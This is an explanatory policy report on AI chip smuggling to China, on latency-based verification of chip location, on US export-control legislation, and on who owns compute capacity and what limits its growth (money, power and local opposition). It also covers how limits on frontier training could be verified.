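BIS had a budget of $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year to enforce controls on everything from aircraft parts to chemicals. Epoch AI thinks smugglers took 280,000 chips into China that year. At $31,000 each, those chips would have been worth about $8.7 billion, or 45 times the bureau's budget. The bureau had about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia. Congress has since raised the budget, but the November rule creates many more applications to review.

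In 2023 BIS reported more than 1,500 end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer has the goods and is using them as promised. These covered every kind of controlled product. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, enough for about 26,000 servers with eight GPUs each, so inspectors could have checked only a small fraction of them.

Inspectors don't need to check every server if they can choose which ones to test. If a tenth of the servers at a site are missing or fake, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^30). If a third are missing or fake, a sample of ten has a 98% chance. But inspectors have to switch the servers on to detect fakes. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in an audit, but the machines on show were dummies, according to the indictment described by EconoTimes.

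Sampling also fails if the owner moves the chips after the visit, as DeepSeek's suppliers allegedly did. Frequent, unannounced visits would make this harder, but a dozen officers cannot carry out many of them. A check over the internet could run every day.

### How a chip can prove where it is

An owner can easily fake an internet address or a GPS signal. Location verification relies instead on the fact that no message can travel faster than light. A typical system works as follows:

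1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and keeps the matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot forge them.
2. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns the signature.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature. The number was new, so the chip cannot have prepared its answer in advance.
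5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's answer arrives 10 ms after the server's request, the signal had at most 5 ms to travel each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the server. It is usually much closer, because cables take indirect routes and the chip needs time to sign its answer. A smuggler can make the chip seem even further away by adding delay, but can't shorten the time the signal needs to travel.

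Radio signals in air travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow for a distance of up to 1,500 km for the same 10 ms round trip. The table applies both speeds to servers in two transit countries. The distances leave out disputed islands in the South China Sea.

| Trusted server | Nearest part of China | Fastest round trip in fibre | Fastest round trip at the speed of light |
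|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, about 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | Yunnan, about 800 km | 8 ms | 5.3 ms |

If a chip responds to the Singapore server in less than 13 ms, it cannot be in mainland China or Hainan. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore, and a signal would take 3 ms to make the round trip through a straight fibre, so a chip in a data centre there should pass even if the actual connection is two or three times slower.

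Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. This is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to identify the building a chip is in. The method also does not detect remote access, because a chip's response does not show who is using it.

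If a smuggler left a computer in Singapore to relay the messages to a chip in Shenzhen, the extra distance would detectably lengthen the delay. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and let the computer in Singapore sign with it, so the system depends on how well the chip protects its key.

Not answering at all is much easier. A chip in Inner Mongolia can work without a connection to the trusted server, and a missing answer could also mean the chip is broken, switched off or behind a faulty network. But if 2,000 servers at one site stopped answering in the same week, the seller would have good reason to send an inspector and hold back the next order. The chips would already be gone, but the seller would find out in days instead of months.

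### What Nvidia already has

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, the feature uses security hardware in the GPU, and Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips.

The current product, Fleet Intelligence, uses a small program on the customer's server to send data about the chips to a cloud service. According to NVIDIA, the service lists a customer's GPUs, monitors their health and uses cryptography to check their integrity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates the GPUs' location from server data and communication delays.

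On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, but it has not said when the requirement will begin. The tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly bought. Even if all the monitored GPUs were B200s, they would make up just over 1% of the computing capacity that American companies had sold by the end of 2025.

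Nvidia has some power to enforce the monitoring programme, because a neocloud needs a steady supply of new chips. In Southeast Asia, cloud companies must join the programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, but it might miss a buyer that orders servers from another manufacturer and does not call itself a cloud company.

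### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn tracking from one company's policy into a legal requirement. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House in May 2025 and led it there with Bill Foster, a Democrat. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips, according to Legis1, a website that follows legislation. Huizenga's amendment that August, published by the US House of Representatives (2025), allowed a year but still required a mechanism "that permits location verification".

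The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, a week after the court unsealed the Super Micro indictment. This version requires a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", and the Commerce Department would choose the method. The options include signals from the chip, inspections and written statements from companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

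That choice will determine whether the law achieves much. Requiring written statements would add to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text describes inspections as "periodic" and does not require them to be random, so a dishonest owner might have time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the concern is sound, since the alleged dummy servers were ready before two different inspections.

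### The year-end defence bill

Supporters have attached the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. House Republicans released the text of the bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), on 8 December 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that the House could vote that week. The bill still had to pass both chambers.

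It combines three earlier bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips that they export.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

The government already refuses to license Blackwells for China, so the 18-month ban would mainly stop the president from changing this policy on his own. The 30-day review could affect the H200, which the president has chosen to allow.

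The defence bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, according to Chris McGuire, a National Security Council official under President Biden. Congress wrote the existing export control law mainly for goods and technology that cross borders, and a customer who rents chips remotely may receive neither. BIS's November rule therefore controls the supply of chips to the data centre instead. A law that covered remote access directly would be harder to challenge in court. The House had already passed a separate bill on remote access in January 2026, and Nvidia now says it wants Congress to authorise the new rules.

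A similar attempt failed in 2025, when Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, another chip export measure, from that year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it. According to Faisal, Senator Jim Banks told Jensen Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign.

### Arguments for and against tracking

Supporters want the government to check the chip itself instead of relying on documents about it. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporters needed confidence that chips would not reach the Chinese military. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants every chip that leaves the country to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". The smuggling cases support their argument. Company-1 allegedly had convincing records, and its broker removed serial-number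 stickers with a hair dryer before an inspection. A secret key stored in a chip could not be transferred to another chip that way.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The claim that they may be infeasible is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own software. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. The claim that the method is untested has more merit, because nobody has published results from a large trial in which skilled opponents tried to cheat.

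Nvidia has also argued that hackers could attack a chip through a back door or a kill switch, which would let someone else shut the chip off. This is a strong argument against kill switches, but signing a random number doesn't give anyone control of the chip or access to the customer's data. Fleet Intelligence does collect other information about the servers, so customers have reason to check what it sends, and they can do so because Nvidia has published the software as open source.

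The signals should cost little because each is a short message, but licences and extra checks can delay sales. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". At $10 million a year per megawatt, a 20 MW data centre that opened a month late would lose about $17 million in revenue, or about 3% of the cost of its servers and networking. Most companies could bear one such delay, but repeated delays might persuade them to build elsewhere.

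Tracking could also drive away Nvidia customers who do not want an American company to monitor their hardware. Nvidia now sells few advanced chips in China, so it has little to lose there. Buyers in other countries have little choice for now, because Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. They could switch to Huawei if tracking or licensing became very burdensome and Huawei had chips to export.

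China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia in July 2025 about possible back doors in the H20 and cited American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied there were any. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that software experts told Reuters a chip could verify its location without becoming less secure. No one has published evidence of a back door, but a Chinese buyer cannot easily prove that a complex foreign chip lacks one. Beijing has other reasons to object, such as wanting its companies to buy domestic chips. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China denounced all three export measures in July 2026, including two unrelated to tracking.

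### Whether legal sales would end smuggling

Some opponents of the controls argue that the United States could end smuggling by selling China more chips. A buyer who can order from Nvidia gets a warranty and has no reason to pay a smuggler's premium. The government would also learn who the buyers were through legal sales. The argument has some support, since $1 billion worth of chips was reportedly smuggled into China while the H20 was banned.

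Smuggling was already widespread in 2024, when Chinese companies could buy H20s legally, because buyers wanted more powerful chips. Legal sales would therefore end the smuggling completely only if the United States allowed China to buy its best chips.

It would then give up most of what the controls are meant to achieve. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as an H100, and each customer can reportedly buy up to 75,000 H200s legally. Nine customers buying that many would receive the equivalent of 675,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

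## Who owns the computing capacity and who can control it

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. About 72% of the capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and 10% in China. Building more takes money, chips, electricity and local permission, and analysts disagree about which is hardest to get. A government that wants to limit AI has to know where the chips are and who is using them.

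### Owners, users and countries

The five companies' 71% share is an estimate of ownership from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have delivered, mainly from those sellers' revenue. It then divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and news reports of large purchases.

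The table gives approximate holdings out of a world total of about 20 million H100e. The figures for Google and Meta are from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The others are Epoch AI estimates reported by longform.social.

| Company | Computing capacity owned, end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million H100e | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million H100e | 17% |
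| Amazon | 2.5 million H100e | 12% |
| Meta | 2.3 million H100e | 11% |
| Oracle | 1 million H100e | 5% |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* bases its national shares on customs records of chip imports and on estimates of domestic production, including Huawei's. It assigns chips to countries by location, regardless of who owns them, so Oracle's data centre in Batam, Indonesia, counts towards the five companies' 71% but not towards the United States' 72%.

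*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) instead added up individual supercomputers and put the United States at 75% and China at 15%. The two methods agree fairly well on the American share, but the Chinese share is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of known Chinese systems as a lower bound because little information about them is public. Smugglers also misdescribe their goods, which makes customs records less reliable.

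Neither method counts the chips Chinese companies rent abroad as part of their capacity. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100e, including rented chips, which would be about 14% of the 20 million.

Ownership is also a poor guide to which developers use the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and the ownership figures list those chips under the cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, based on the 1.9 GW of data centre capacity that OpenAI disclosed. Anthropic probably had at least a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned far more than any of them, but about half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, and other products such as recommender systems also used some. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, may therefore have had no more than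 OpenAI.

The five best-equipped developers, including the laboratories at Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's capacity. The exact share depends on how many of the 20 million H100e were running, which was about 16 million if installation takes three months and about 12 million if it takes six.

Use of computing capacity may soon become more concentrated. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple theirs each year while the world's triples. Their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. This would require a great deal of money, and the two companies would still depend on the companies they rent from. For example, Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX, a competitor.

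### The money a new builder needs

A gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build, so very few companies can pay for one from their own funds. The Carnegie Endowment expects the largest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US GDP. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the five big owners would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings.

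A company without such reserves needs a customer whose promise to pay will satisfy lenders. Epoch AI does not expect financing to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the leading developers, given the backing Anthropic has found. Chinese developers have less revenue to show lenders. According to Epoch AI, the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

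The leading AI supercomputers may become far too expensive for most governments as well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that if the trends up to early 2025 continued, the leading machine in 2030 would contain $200 billion of hardware and need 9 GW of power.

### Whether electricity is the tightest limit

Electricity may be the next obstacle for an American company that has the money. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* that electricity is the tightest limit on the country's computing capacity. Its later paper, *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, extends this argument to AI progress as a whole.

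The most detailed figures come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts to the industry. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast in *US Grid Constraints* that American data centres will add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. They expect power companies to add only about 15 GW a year of capacity that grid operators can rely on at peak times, rising to 20 GW or more by the end of the decade. The nominal capacity of new solar farms and batteries is much higher, but solar farms produce nothing after dark and a four-hour battery cannot cover a six-hour shortage. They calculate that the grid's spare capacity will run out by 2027.

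Gas turbines and the transformers that connect them to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. A utility may promise a developer 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from NYU DRI, a research institute at New York University, cites even longer waits of four to five years for transformers and notes that China is the largest producer of this equipment.

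The main shortages are of grid connections and reliable peak capacity. Works in Progress describes the problem as connecting a rapid influx of new customers. ITIF, a think tank that favours faster technological development, recommends in *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) speeding up connections for every kind of project, including housing and hospitals, instead of restricting data centres.

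Epoch AI's researchers accept that these delays exist but doubt that they will stop companies that can afford the chips. Their argument, as Ostrovsky puts it, is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company willing to pay for chips will probably be willing to pay for power. Epoch AI models a site with 1 GW of IT power and finds a total cost of $8.5 billion a year. With electricity at $60 per MWh, a PUE of 1.2 and 80% use, the main parts are roughly:

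- electricity: 1,000 MW × 1.2 × 0.8 × 8,760 hours × $60 = $0.5 billion a year, or 6% of the total
- servers and networking: $26 billion ÷ 5 years = $5.2 billion a year, or 61%

Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total by only 6%. The investment firm Bernstein, cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, assumes a much higher price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, at which electricity for a gigawatt of capacity costs $1.3 billion a year. That is still a quarter of the annual cost of the servers and networking.

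ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that American data centres are more cost-efficient than Chinese ones because they have better chips, even though electricity is cheaper in China.

Companies are already buying on-site generators so that their AI data centres can avoid the grid. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of firm orders for this equipment. One of the largest projects is an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of IT power and more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each. The number of manufacturers with large orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year, because developers who could not get large turbines bought smaller engines and fuel cells.

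An on-site plant for a gigawatt of IT power costs about $5 billion, which adds 13% to the $38 billion for the data centre. Holbrook and colleagues say that income from answering paid requests can reach $100 billion a year per gigawatt, enough to cover the plant in less than 20 days. The $100 billion figure looks much too high as an average. Anthropic's revenue was running at $30 billion a year in spring 2026, and it had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, which gives at most $21 billion a year per gigawatt. Even at that rate, three months of revenue would equal the cost of the plant.

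Some developers have also lowered their reliability requirements. Meta aims for only 99% availability at many of its own AI data centres, which allows almost 88 hours of downtime a year, and does without backup generators there. This makes on-site power more practical, because much of its extra cost comes from spare engines that rarely run.

The orders are still far from becoming working plants. Holbrook and colleagues expected only about 3 GW of American IT capacity to run on its own power by the end of 2026. Permit delays forced Oracle to change the equipment at a 1.3 GW site, where the gas pipeline is also late. Lenders want a plant to have a customer before they finance it, but customers want a credible schedule, which the developer cannot offer until it has paid deposits on the equipment.

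The evidence favours Epoch AI's view for the richest companies over several years. Power determines when their sites open and adds to the cost, but it has not stopped them from building. A smaller company that cannot commit billions of dollars early may be limited more by power than by chips, while in China chips are the greater limit.

### Local opposition

Money is less useful for overcoming local opposition to data centres. Residents object to noise, pollution, water use and higher electricity bills, and some local governments have responded by temporarily banning new projects. A Heatmap report listed in the newsletter Faster, Please! covers lawsuits by opponents of the bans, who argue that they are unconstitutional.

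According to Gil Gatson's website, local opposition has blocked or delayed at least 16 projects worth $64 billion. That total deserves caution because it comes from a personal site. If the $64 billion includes the computers, the projects come to about 1.7 GW. If it covers only buildings and electrical equipment, at $12 billion per gigawatt, they come to more than 5 GW. Either amount is well below the 21 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2026.

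A ban in one county usually moves a project elsewhere. Developers already choose states that issue permits quickly, as xAI did with its turbines in Mississippi. Local bans would limit national computing capacity only if they spread to most of the places with enough land, gas and transmission lines.

That is possible if AI itself becomes unpopular. Brad Carson, a former congressman quoted in *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, cites polls in which 70 to 90% of Americans are sceptical of AI and want heavy regulation. He expects trouble if the public has to help pay for a new grid to serve a technology that its developers say will take people's jobs. However, people who want AI regulated do not necessarily oppose a data centre in their county, especially if it pays a lot of tax.

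### Exchanging power for chips in the Gulf

Some countries have energy and money but cannot make advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates is the clearest example. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, owns the Stargate UAE campus, which OpenAI is to use. Epoch AI expected the site to have about 250,000 H100e in December 2026 and 2 million at the start of 2028. The 2028 figure is higher than the roughly 1.8 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips.

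The arrangement gives OpenAI another place to build. The UAE gets a large stock of American chips on its territory, and the United States can attach conditions to the sale. American influence is greatest before delivery, since officials cannot easily remove chips from Abu Dhabi afterwards. They can still block replacements and newer models, which matters because an accelerator loses much of its advantage within a few years.

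The Gulf also carries risks that Texas does not. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz caused by the war in Iran could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably would not derail the worldwide growth in computing.

Few other countries could host a fleet of data centres as large as America's. In late 2025 Epoch AI forecast that American AI data centres would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The higher figure equals about 5% of the electricity generated in the United States and 2.5% in China, but 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom. The last three countries could still build a few gigawatt-scale campuses if they were willing to give AI a noticeable share of their power.

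### What a government can see and stop

A gigawatt campus is very hard to hide. Its cooling equipment normally has to stand outdoors, and thousands of workers from many companies help build it. Epoch AI has already found sites that hold nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity, and a government could add utility contracts, tax records and inspections to the public evidence.

Finding a campus does not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia had 490,000 H100 equivalents in October 2026, six times as much as Huawei's site at Horinger. Its data do not include the campus's owner or users. Only the operator's contracts and network records could show whose models run there.

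| Type of capacity | How a government could find it | How it could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Gigawatt campus on the grid | Satellite images, utility contract, building permits | Disconnect it or refuse permits |
| Gigawatt campus with its own power | Satellite images, air permit, gas supply | Shut the generators or cut off the gas |
| Cluster of 10 to 25 MW | Chip sales records, inspections | Seize the chips or block further sales |
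| Rented chips | The cloud company's customer records | Order the company to close the account |

Governments need good records and a willingness to act if they are to use these powers. Texas officials lacked even a complete list of the state's data centres. A government that uses a data centre for its own defence may also be reluctant to shut it down, as the Justice Department's support for xAI in Mississippi suggests.

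Concentrated ownership makes intervention easier inside the United States. Orders to five companies would cover most of the world's capacity, including much of what OpenAI and Anthropic rent. They would not cover smuggled chips or small private clusters.

### Training across several sites

Developers can also divide one training run among several data centres. In the simplest version, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then exchange their changes to the model so that all the copies match.

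The exchange requires a very fast connection. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, each stored in two bytes, one full set of changes is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a line that carries a trillion bits a second takes 16 seconds. If each step of calculation takes ten seconds, the chips would be idle for longer than they were calculating. If the sites exchange changes only once every hundred steps, the chips are idle less than 2% of the time, but the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the training less effective.

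Google already trains across several sites on a large scale, according to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises an interview with SemiAnalysis. Google uses its own long-distance fibre to link data centres up to about 100 miles apart, so it can combine several sites of 200 to 500 MW instead of looking for one site with 1.5 GW. SemiAnalysis said that no other large cloud company had matched this.

The evidence for training across more distant sites is still mostly theoretical. A report listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes how a 10 GW training run could work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The report predicted that developers would build single sites of several gigawatts first, because one site is simpler to run and has fewer network connections that can fail.

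This kind of distribution solves a power problem but hides very little. Each of the dozen sites would need more than 800 MW and would be as visible as Stargate Abilene. To avoid notice, a developer would have to use data centres of ordinary size, and the number required depends on the model:

- Grok 4, the largest known training run by Epoch AI's count, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Over 100 days, with chips working at 30% of their peak rate, that takes about 97,500 H100e. Blackwell chips providing this capacity need about 70 MW, which would fit into three data centres of 25 MW.
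- Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that the largest run two years later would need about 2.5 million H100e. At the 1,200 H100e per megawatt of Colossus 2, that is about 2,100 MW, or more than 80 data centres of 25 MW.

A secret group could plausibly repeat a frontier training run from 2025 in this way. To carry out one at the frontier of late 2027, it would have to link dozens of sites with very fast network connections and acquire millions of chips without attracting attention.

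### Verifying a limit on AI

Proposals to limit or pause frontier AI usually focus on hardware, because chips and power stations are easier to count than software or ideas. An agreement might cap the number of operations in a training run, for example, and require the owner of any cluster above a certain size to declare it. Inspectors would then have four main tasks:

1. Chip manufacturers report the serial number and buyer of every accelerator, and inspectors put these in a register.
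2. Owners declare where each chip is and report when they move, sell or scrap it.
3. Inspectors compare the register with the chips on site, the electricity use and satellite images. Location verification could help between visits.
4. They check what the chips are doing.

The register is practical for new chips because very few factories can make them. Registering the millions already sold is harder, as the disagreement over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs shows. If the register missed even 0.5% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, the missing chips would be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 100 days. The 660,000 H100e that smugglers may have taken into China would be enough for almost seven such runs at once. But a run that needs 2.5 million H100e would take an eighth of all the capacity sold by the end of 2025, and even a mediocre register should reveal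 a gap of that size.

Checking what the chips are doing may be the hardest task, because a pause on training would probably still allow data centres to answer users' requests, and inspectors would have to tell the two uses apart. They could look for the power swings that training causes, but the batteries and software that protect the grid from those swings would also hide them. They could also examine the network, since a large training run needs fast links among thousands of chips, while one copy of a model can answer requests on far fewer. An operator determined to cheat could describe training as some other large calculation, so inspectors would probably need access to records of the programs that ran.

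One objection is that such a system would concentrate power further. If a government must approve every large cluster, companies that already have them gain an advantage over newcomers, and officials can choose which developers survive. Exempting small clusters would reduce this problem, but it would also let anyone avoid the rules by splitting a training run across several exempt clusters. An international agreement would need inspectors trusted by both the United States and China, because the United States has most of the chips and could otherwise use the rules to preserve its lead.

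Critics also worry about secret sites. A company would struggle to hide a gigawatt campus from its own government, but a government could hide a smaller one from other countries. It could put 70 MW of chips among ordinary data centres, or release the heat into a river so that the site needed no cooling towers. Foreign inspectors would then have to rely on chip records, intelligence or people willing to report the site.

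More efficient algorithms would weaken any fixed limit, even with perfect inspections. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that takes 2.5 million H100e at first would take about 310,000 after three years, less than half the central estimate for the chips smuggled into China. Regulators could stop factories from making better chips but could not easily stop researchers from finding better methods, so they would have to keep lowering the limit. Each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.
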